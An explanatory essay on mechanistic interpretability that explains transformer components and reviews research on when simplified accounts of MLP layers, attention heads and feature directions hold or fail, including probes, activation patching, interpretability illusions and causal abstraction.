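# When simplified accounts of neural network components hold and when they fail

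## The parts of a transformer and three common accounts of them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Developers choose the design and the training process, and training then sets the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does with a given input. Nobody chose those numbers, so even the developers can't say offhand what any group of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out.

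Researchers often sum up what a part of a model does in one short statement, or account, such as "this layer stores facts" or "that unit copies names". Three accounts are especially common: MLP layers are key-value memories, attention heads look things up, and features are directions. Stating them exactly requires some technical concepts, nearly all of which apply even when a model completes a prompt as short as "The Eiffel Tower is in".

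### Tokens and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text, sometimes in odd places, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran a close variant of this prompt through Ministral-3-8B, a model of about eight billion parameters. That model's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes The, E, iff, el, Tower, is, in, with a special token in front to mark the start of the text.

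A table inside the model assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The list is long: 4,096 numbers per token in the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines. Each position in the prompt keeps its own running vector from here to the end, and the layers change it only by adding to it. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer). For position $i$ and layer $l$:

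$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $a$ is the sum of what the layer's heads add and $m$ is what its MLP adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers have no other way to pass anything on. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it by adding the opposite vector. Papers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it.

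Only the attention heads move information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. So the last token, "in", is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position.

### Attention heads

At the bottom of the stack, the vector at "in" encodes little more than the word "in". Anything about towers has to arrive through the heads. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds at position $i$ in a form equivalent to this:

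$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The right-hand formula, the query-key part, determines how much the head reads from each position. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current position's vector into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each available position into a key. The dot product of the query and each key gives a score for that position. The scores are divided by the square root of $d_h$, the length of the query and key vectors (often 64 or 128), to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function then converts them into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. In the left-hand formula, the output-value part, $W_V W_O$ transforms the vector at each position, and the head writes the sum of these transformed vectors, weighted by the attention weights.

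If a head at "in" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Tower" and 0.2 on "The", it adds 0.8 times the transformed "Tower" vector plus 0.2 times the transformed "The" vector to the vector at "in". The weights don't show what information the head moved. It might be that the subject is a landmark, or that it is in France, or next to nothing. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and what it moves are separable. If we record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

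After the first layer, $x_j$ no longer represents only the token at $j$. By the middle of the model, the vector at "Tower" includes information from "Eiffel" to its left, along with whatever the MLP layers have added. Different heads also draw on different parts of a prompt. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that, on sentences asking which sport a named athlete plays, some heads attend mostly to the name, some mostly to the words about sport, and some to both.

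### MLP layers

An MLP layer works on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the rows of two parameter matrices, $K$ and $V$. Despite the letters, these have nothing to do with the keys and values inside an attention head. The function $f$ acts on one number at a time; a common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

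Each $i$ in the sum refers to one neuron, which has a fixed input vector $k_i$, a fixed output vector $v_i$, and an activation $f(x \cdot k_i)$ that changes with the text. With ReLU, the neuron adds three times $v_i$ to the stream if $x \cdot k_i$ is 3, and nothing if it is −2. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

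Many newer designs multiply each activation by a second, separately computed number before the sum. Others keep several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and route each token to a few of them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that every expert still reads from and writes into the same residual stream.

### Output scores

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the score for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues describe how researchers use these terms to ask which components raised the score for "Paris". But transformers rescale the vector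 just before this step by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the score splits into these terms only if one treats that factor as a constant.

The logit lens applies the output step early, to the unfinished vector at a middle layer. In the lecture slides *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) asks students to guess the layer at which "Paris" first ranks highest for the Eiffel prompt. In the run by He and colleagues on "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris", one model first ranks "Paris" highest at layer 23 of 34, at the word "in". "City" ranks first at layers 20 and 21, and "place" at layer 22. From layer 23 on, "Paris" stays first except at layer 32, where "the" ranks first.

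The same column has "favor" on top at seven of the eight layers from 6 to 13, and the fragment "uncomfort" at layers 1 to 3, which does not fit easily with a model narrowing down from a place, to a city, to Paris. Training fitted the unembedding matrix to the last layer's vectors, so nonsense from a lower layer may only reflect a mismatch between the matrix and that layer's vectors, and be no evidence of what the layer computed. Sensible words from a middle layer deserve some caution for the same reason.

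### Activations, directions and features

An activation is any number or vector that a model computes while it processes an input. Activations change from prompt to prompt, unlike parameters, which stay the same.

Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust all the matrices connected to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The equations therefore give no reason to treat a single number in the stream, say the 17th of 4,096, as a meaningful unit. Rotating the neurons in an MLP layer would change the result, because $f$ acts on each neuron separately. This is why researchers look for meaning in individual neurons inside an MLP layer, and in directions everywhere else.

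A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. The dot product of an activation with a direction is a number that measures how far the activation extends that way, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation changes that number. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as "this sentence is in French" or "the subject is a landmark". Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Ferrando and colleagues note that most authors mean a property a human could recognise, though some want to allow for properties no human has a word for.

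To test whether activations carry some property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. For example, one can run a batch of positive and a batch of negative sentences through a model, save the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier to tell the batches apart. The classifier defines a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two batches. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers in a network's hidden layers. The comparison also illustrates a limitation of probes, since a reading of 40 degrees doesn't establish that the heat has any effect. Similarly, an accurate probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the model may not use it.

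A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream during a run to change the output. Minneker gives the usual recipe, which is to average the activations over a set of honest prompts, subtract the average over a set of deceptive ones, and add some multiple of the difference at a chosen layer. This requires no retraining. The side effects can be considerable because the added vector acts on every input, including those unrelated to honesty.

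### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by zeroing it or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this to attention. They collected about 1,200 factual prompts that a 48-layer version of GPT-2 completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They then zeroed every attention weight from the last position to the subject's tokens, in a window of nine layers at a time. With the window in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The equivalent for the Eiffel prompt would be to stop all heads at "in" from attending to E, iff, el and Tower. The drop shows that information the answer depends on travels along that route at those layers, but it doesn't show what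 that information is.

Activation patching tests what an activation causes by replacing it with one from another input. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose expected completion is "Seattle", and saved all the activations. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one saved vector, at one position and one layer. If this makes "Seattle" more likely again, that vector held something the answer depends on. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points.

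Both methods disturb the model, which makes their results harder to interpret. Zeroed or noisy activations may be unlike any that occur in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a small effect doesn't prove that the missing component normally does nothing.

### The three accounts

In the key-value account of MLP layers, each neuron's input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text. Its output vector is a value, a stored piece of information that the neuron adds to the residual stream when the pattern appears.

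In the lookup account, each attention head finds the earlier positions that match its query and copies a particular kind of information from them.

According to the direction account of features, each property a model represents has its own fixed direction in activation space, and how far the activation extends along that direction indicates how strongly the property is present.

Together, the three accounts suggest a short explanation of the Eiffel prompt. At "Tower", neurons match the name and add what the model has stored about the monument to the stream, including its location, which is represented as a direction. A head at "in" with a query for places finds a match at "Tower" and copies that direction to "in". The unembedding matrix then turns it into a high score for "Paris". Geva and colleagues saw attention perform the final extraction in about 70% of the predictions they examined,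 so the explanation has some empirical support but does not cover every case.

A short explanation like this is appealing because a complete one can be too long for anyone to take in, even for a toy model. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a one-layer transformer with no MLP layers, exactly, as tables of which tokens make which other tokens more likely. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's output-value table has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers write that no mystery remains about how such a model works, but that there is far too much in it for anyone to hold in their head.

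Researchers want short accounts for practical reasons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) include among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. A monitor for deception would need little computation if deception were a direction, since it could track one number instead of thousands at every layer. An engineer could correct an outdated fact by changing one entry, provided that facts are stored as entries and that entry does nothing else. Prediction is the most demanding use, because the account has to hold on text that nobody used to find it. Sharkey and colleagues also doubt that neurons, heads and layers are the right pieces to describe, because engineers drew those divisions and a trained network need not divide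 its work the same way.

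## What it takes for a simplified account to be true

An account can be good enough for monitoring a model but useless for editing it or predicting what it will do with unfamiliar text. The claim "this neuron recognises French" may mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher picks out one neuron in a middle MLP layer and proposes that it recognises French text and makes the model continue in French. (The neuron is invented.)

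The algebraic claim is that the neuron's equation fits the account. The neuron adds $f(x \cdot k)\,v$ to the residual stream, so one can call $k$ the pattern for French and $v$ the push towards French words. But every neuron has an equation of this form, even one with random weights. The account can therefore be wrong even though the algebra is correct, for example if the neuron is active on semicolons, surnames and the word "Tuesday".

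The descriptive claim is that the neuron's activity and output match the account on a sample of inputs. Suppose the researcher runs 10,000 English and French news articles through the model and finds that the neuron is active only on the French ones, and that $v$ raises the scores of French words. The researcher then sets the neuron to zero, and the model still produces fluent French because dozens of other neurons have the same effect. The descriptive claim is true in this case, but the causal claim, that changing the neuron changes the model's behaviour as the account predicts, is false.

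Now suppose the ablation had worked. Without the neuron, the model switches to English, and activating the neuron in the middle of an English article makes the model switch to French. The causal claim is then true for news articles. But in text messages, where French writers often leave out the accents, the neuron is inactive and the model still writes French. The neuron is also highly active on Portuguese recipes. In the original sample, only the French articles contained accented letters, and the neuron was responding to those. So the general claim, that the account still holds on inputs unlike those used to find it, is false.

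Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model computes, but this can mean two things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps in between match as well. For example, someone who adds up a bill and someone who reads the printed total give the same answer by different steps. Most tests look at outputs, so an explanation can pass a test even though the model gets its answer in a different way. Such explanations are called interpretability illusions.

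### Descriptions that depend on the sample

Researchers usually investigate what a component responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a 2018 language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They use "neuron" to mean one of those numbers in the final layer, rather than a hidden unit of an MLP layer.

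Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those with the highest values on neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date. In a large sample of sentences from online novels, the top ones described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had good reason to settle on a label for the neuron.

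Two annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group held the highest-scoring sentences for a neuron or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the neuron groups but only 14% of the randomly drawn groups, so they were not simply seeing patterns in any set of sentences. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. And when the groups held the highest-scoring sentences for random directions instead of neurons, both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of them.

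Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. The four collections also occupy different regions, which a simple linear classifier can tell apart, so the outermost neighbourhood changes with the collection. Steady trends didn't transfer well between collections either. In the novels, 27% of the word–neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's value increased, compared with 22.7% in the Wikipedia question-answering passages. Only 7.4% did so in both, little more than the 6% expected if the two lists were unrelated.

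Another way to test an account of a component is to replace the component with a simplified version that keeps only what the account mentions, then check whether the model still gives the same answers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tried this on small transformers they had trained to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The single attention head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers simplified this head by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most over 1,000 training strings.

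The model reduced to four directions gave nearly the same answers as the original on new strings whose sequence of openings and closings had occurred in training. On sequences that had not occurred in training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% right. A simplified version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original handled.

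Another simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. It made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention across positions. This version matched the original on everything except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better, so forecasts of the model's behaviour there would have been too optimistic. One therefore can't assume that a simplified version understates what the model can do and adjust for that.

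The same thing happened with four-layer models that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified one head at a time, the simplified and original models agreed less often on the new languages than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and there was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting.

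Friedman and colleagues suspect that such simplifications keep the features that vary most, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and drop weaker ones that the model needs only on harder inputs. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might preserve some of the weaker features, but it would not help with an important feature that varies little.

### Interventions that work by an unused route

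Causal claims require interventions, and these have a problem of their own: an intervention can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. Suppose a component has activation $h_A$ on one prompt and $h_B$ on another. Patching along a direction $v$ (of length one) replaces only the part of $h_B$ that lies along $v$:

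$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

A toy network copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. An input $x$ produces $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Since $h_1$ does not affect the output and $h_2$ is always zero in normal use, $h_3$ carries the number. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching $h_3$ turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, even though $h_3$ still holds 1. The output changes because the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs moves $h_2$ away from zero, which never happens in normal use. A researcher watching only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction stores the number.

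In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so the activations can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues studied prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model completes these with the other name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that a few attention heads pass on which of the two names came first, and that the MLP layers between those heads and the output contribute little. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it gives the outputs the account predicts. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. At 100% the average gap is zero, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher on average.

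| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction inside it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the residual stream is real and the one in the MLP layer is an illusion.

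In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that $h_3$ in the toy network would also fail the test in the table's third and fifth rows, which removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching along the second part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. In their view, a network's activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, and a good representation can include some of that variation.

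They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They say a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure. The gap measure can also mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap shrinks by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues used this measure because several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single component that moves the scores halfway is important even if it doesn't flip any answers.

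Wu and colleagues are right about the toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden units would exchange the roles of the good and bad directions. The GPT-2 case differs because patching the whole MLP layer has no useful effect, while patching the toy network's whole hidden layer changes the output to 5. If patching a whole layer doesn't change the answer, it is hard to see how one direction inside that layer could be the model's normal channel for the information.

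*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that various common interventions push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that trigger dormant behaviour. To tell these cases apart, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

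DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted pathways when these worked by driving individual neurons outside their normal range. Two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting interventions that used a planted pathway on this task, because those interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than the ones that didn't.

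In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, also unmodified, the share was about 30% on a verb-agreement task among the successes that remained when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal. Their check is also unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural. So far, it seems that optimised searches will use a hidden pathway if there is one, and that the smaller models tested have few that this check can detect.

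### Circuits in a changed context

A simplified account often describes a circuit, a set of components and connections that together perform a task. To test such an account, researchers keep the circuit, replace the signals that reach it from the rest of the network, and score how closely the output matches the full model's. Many papers call this score faithfulness. The replacement signals may be zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt (resampling). All three change the circuit's inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect context distortion.

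The researchers compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on unseen prompts. For one task, they counted correct answers instead. The circuits came from four automated search methods, applied to four tasks in pretrained language models. With resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. This error rate could depend heavily on the choice of replacement. On a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt, and with circuits that the researchers had edited by hand, it was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs ranked wrongly with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

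Many of the errors were small. Among the hand-edited circuits for the four tasks, the median loss with resampling was one percentage point, and 333 of 2,879 errors caused a loss of five points or more. Agreement with the model is also an imperfect measure, since Geng and colleagues measured it under resampling too. It counts matching answers, while the score compares whole probability distributions, so some disagreement between the two is likely in any case.

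Their follow-up experiment is harder to dismiss. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, left the circuits unchanged, and restored some of the original signals from outside them. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts when restored. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of signals was enough. The high success rate is less surprising given that they made up to 50 attempts per pair, but the result still shows that a few signals from outside a circuit can determine whether it seems faithful. A circuit might therefore score badly because it is wrong, or because it is right but depends on something the researchers removed.

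### Matching a network to an algorithm

A stricter definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm might avoid these difficulties. The best-developed one is causal abstraction. The researcher writes the algorithm as a graph of variables and specifies a mapping from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the variables and the matching interventions on the activations always have matching results.

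*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name. If we overwrite the variable with its value from an ABAB sentence, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead. The network matches the algorithm on this swap if it also outputs "Kristi" when we overwrite the corresponding part of its activations in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two outputs match.

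To say which part of the activations matches the variable, researchers use an alignment map $\varphi$, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as new coordinates $z = \varphi(h)$. Some coordinates stand for the variable. The swap takes these from the source sentence, keeps the rest from the base sentence, and converts back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(z^{\text{variable}}_{\text{source}},\; z^{\text{rest}}_{\text{base}}\big)$$

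If $\varphi$ leaves the activations unchanged, the variable has to be stored in particular neurons. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, the variable can lie along any set of directions, and DAS normally searches for such directions. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\varphi$ to be either.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction the definition is empty. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. There is always some $\varphi$ that gives a perfect match, at least for swaps whose values come from real inputs, on four further conditions:

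- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second condition matters most. If every input produces unique activations, then the activations identify the input, and $\varphi$ can act as an enormous lookup table that sends each swap to whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. The match then comes from how $\varphi$ was constructed and is not evidence of how the network normally gets its answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

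Maps that can be trained in practice can also match an algorithm to an untrained model. In one experiment, $\varphi$ was a small neural network trained to match the names algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. At every size, the match reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With $\varphi$ restricted to linear maps, only the fully trained model came close.

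Philosophers discuss a version of this problem in which almost any physical system can be said to run almost any program, given enough freedom in labelling its states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that many expected causal requirements to block such arguments, but interprets the theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind that these requirements don't block.

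The obvious remedy, restricting $\varphi$ to linear maps, assumes that features are directions, which is one of the accounts that need testing. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Testing on new inputs is a better defence. When Sutter and colleagues trained $\varphi$ on one set of names and tested it on another, the match collapsed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

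Defenders of mechanistic interpretability reply that a genuine explanation has to meet conditions that a lookup table does not. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it must be about the model itself rather than the wider system. It must be "ontic", referring to things that really exist in the model rather than to whatever makes a reader feel they have understood. It must set out causes step by step, and it must be possible to prove it false. They also tie understanding to compression, but the compression has to be of a kind that helps people understand, since a zip file is compressed and explains nothing. They argue that a network that generalises must contain some structure to which an explanation can be faithful. In their formal definition, an explanation is faithful on a given distribution of inputs to the extent that its intermediate states match the model's activations at each layer.

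This excludes the lookup table, but comparing "the order is ABBA" with a vector of several hundred numbers still requires choosing a mapping between them, which again raises the question of how complicated that mapping may be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the whole project depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn.

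*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated set of questions, and judging it by its errors on those questions. This is because large networks often contain several routes that would each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and there may be no fact about which one is correct.

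### Random baselines and other checks

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found apparent responses in some brain regions. The equivalent test for language models is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted with some success whether film reviews were positive or negative. Circuit searches and sparse autoencoders have produced similar results.

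A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn to spot "terrible" even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The important measure is therefore how far the result on the trained model exceeds the result on the random one. Other baselines test narrower points. For instance, randomising a single block of layers helps to show whether the finding depends on what that block has learned, and a partly trained checkpoint can show whether the finding was present before the model acquired the skill.

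To test the account of the invented French neuron, a careful researcher would first write down what the account predicts and which result would refute it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most work in mechanistic interpretability still describes a finished model and seldom predicts anything. The researcher would then find the neuron's top examples in several different kinds of text, such as news, text messages, recipes and computer code. They would mix these with examples from a random direction or a random copy of the model, and have people label them all without knowing which came from the neuron.

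To test the causal claim, the researcher would replace the neuron's activation with zero, with its average, and with values from other prompts, since an effect that appears only with zeros may be caused by the zeros themselves. Switching the neuron on should produce the claimed effect at strengths that occur in ordinary text. If the account involves a trained direction or map, the test prompts should contain words and names absent from its training, and the researcher should also patch the whole layer to see whether it carries the information in normal use. The work would also be worth repeating on a second model. Biderman and colleagues remark that when somebody finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, we typically don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether it would reappear if training started from a different random seed.

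The text messages and the Portuguese recipes would refute the French account at the last stage. The researcher could propose instead that the neuron responds to accented letters, but would then have to test again from the start, beginning with German.

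## MLP layers as key-value memories

The key-value account compares an MLP layer with a kind of network that engineers designed as a memory. In 2015 Sukhbaatar, Weston and Fergus described such a neural memory. It holds a list of pairs, each with a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Given an input $x$, it scores every key by its dot product with $x$, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the values. If the rows of $K$ are the keys and the rows of $V$ are the values, the memory and an MLP layer look like this:

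$$\text{MN}(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V \qquad\qquad \text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

Geva and colleagues point out that an MLP layer differs from a key-value neural memory only in the function applied to $x \cdot k_i$, the dot product of the input and each key. The neural memory uses a softmax, which normalises the match scores across keys, whereas the MLP's activation $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is an unnormalised match score.

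The difference matters because each entry's activation in an MLP layer depends only on its own score, so any number of entries can be active at once. Suppose three keys have scores of 2, 1 and −2. Softmax gives them weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while ReLU gives activations of 2, 1 and 0. If a fourth key also scores 2, the first weight falls to 0.42, but the first activation stays at 2. If every score is negative, the ReLU layer adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas the neural memory still returns a mixture of its values with weights that sum to 1.

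The algebraic claim is true of any MLP layer, but it doesn't establish that the neurons are the entries. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues about linear layers trained by gradient descent. Each training step adds a term to the weights, so one can write the trained layer as a memory whose keys are the training inputs and whose values are the error signals. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for MLPs. For any large and varied enough set of inputs, the layer is exactly equal to a memory with one entry per input, whose value is the layer's own output on that input. The same layer therefore has many key-value descriptions, and the equations give no reason to prefer the one with an entry per neuron.

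### What the keys match

Geva and colleagues started from the algebra and claimed that each key captures a pattern in the text so far, and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

To test the first half, they sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, 160 keys in all. For each key, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 prefixes shared. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern.

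One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 matched text that ended partway through a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, often a shared last word, and those in layers 10 to 16 were more often about a topic. A second experiment, on 1,600 keys, supported this. Deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the difference was smaller in the upper layers.

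The pattern a key matches can be shallow. Nearly all of the top prefixes for one layer-5 key end in "press", but some are about pressing a button in a video game and others lead up to "press conference".

This is decent evidence that the strongest activations have something in common, but weaker evidence that the key detects that thing. The 25 prefixes are a tiny fraction of the text, and they don't show what the neuron does at ordinary activation strengths. One person annotated each key, and the experiment didn't compare keys with random directions, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns about as often as in neurons. The average of 3.6 patterns per key also fits poorly with the idea that each entry is for one thing.

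### What the values predict

To test the second half of the claim, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output embeddings, as the logit lens does with the residual stream, to get a ranking of the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the token that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key.

In layers 1 to 10, a neuron's key and value almost never agreed in this sense. The agreement rate rose from layer 11, reaching about 3.5%, or roughly 140 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer.

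The researchers compare this 3.5% with 0.0004%, the rate for a token picked at random from the vocabulary. That baseline is too easy to beat, because it gives rare words the same chance as "the". But the test is strict. A value that promotes city names in general would fail it whenever the next word was a city other than the one it ranks highest. A less strict measure, the rank that the value gives to the actual next token, also improved towards the upper layers.

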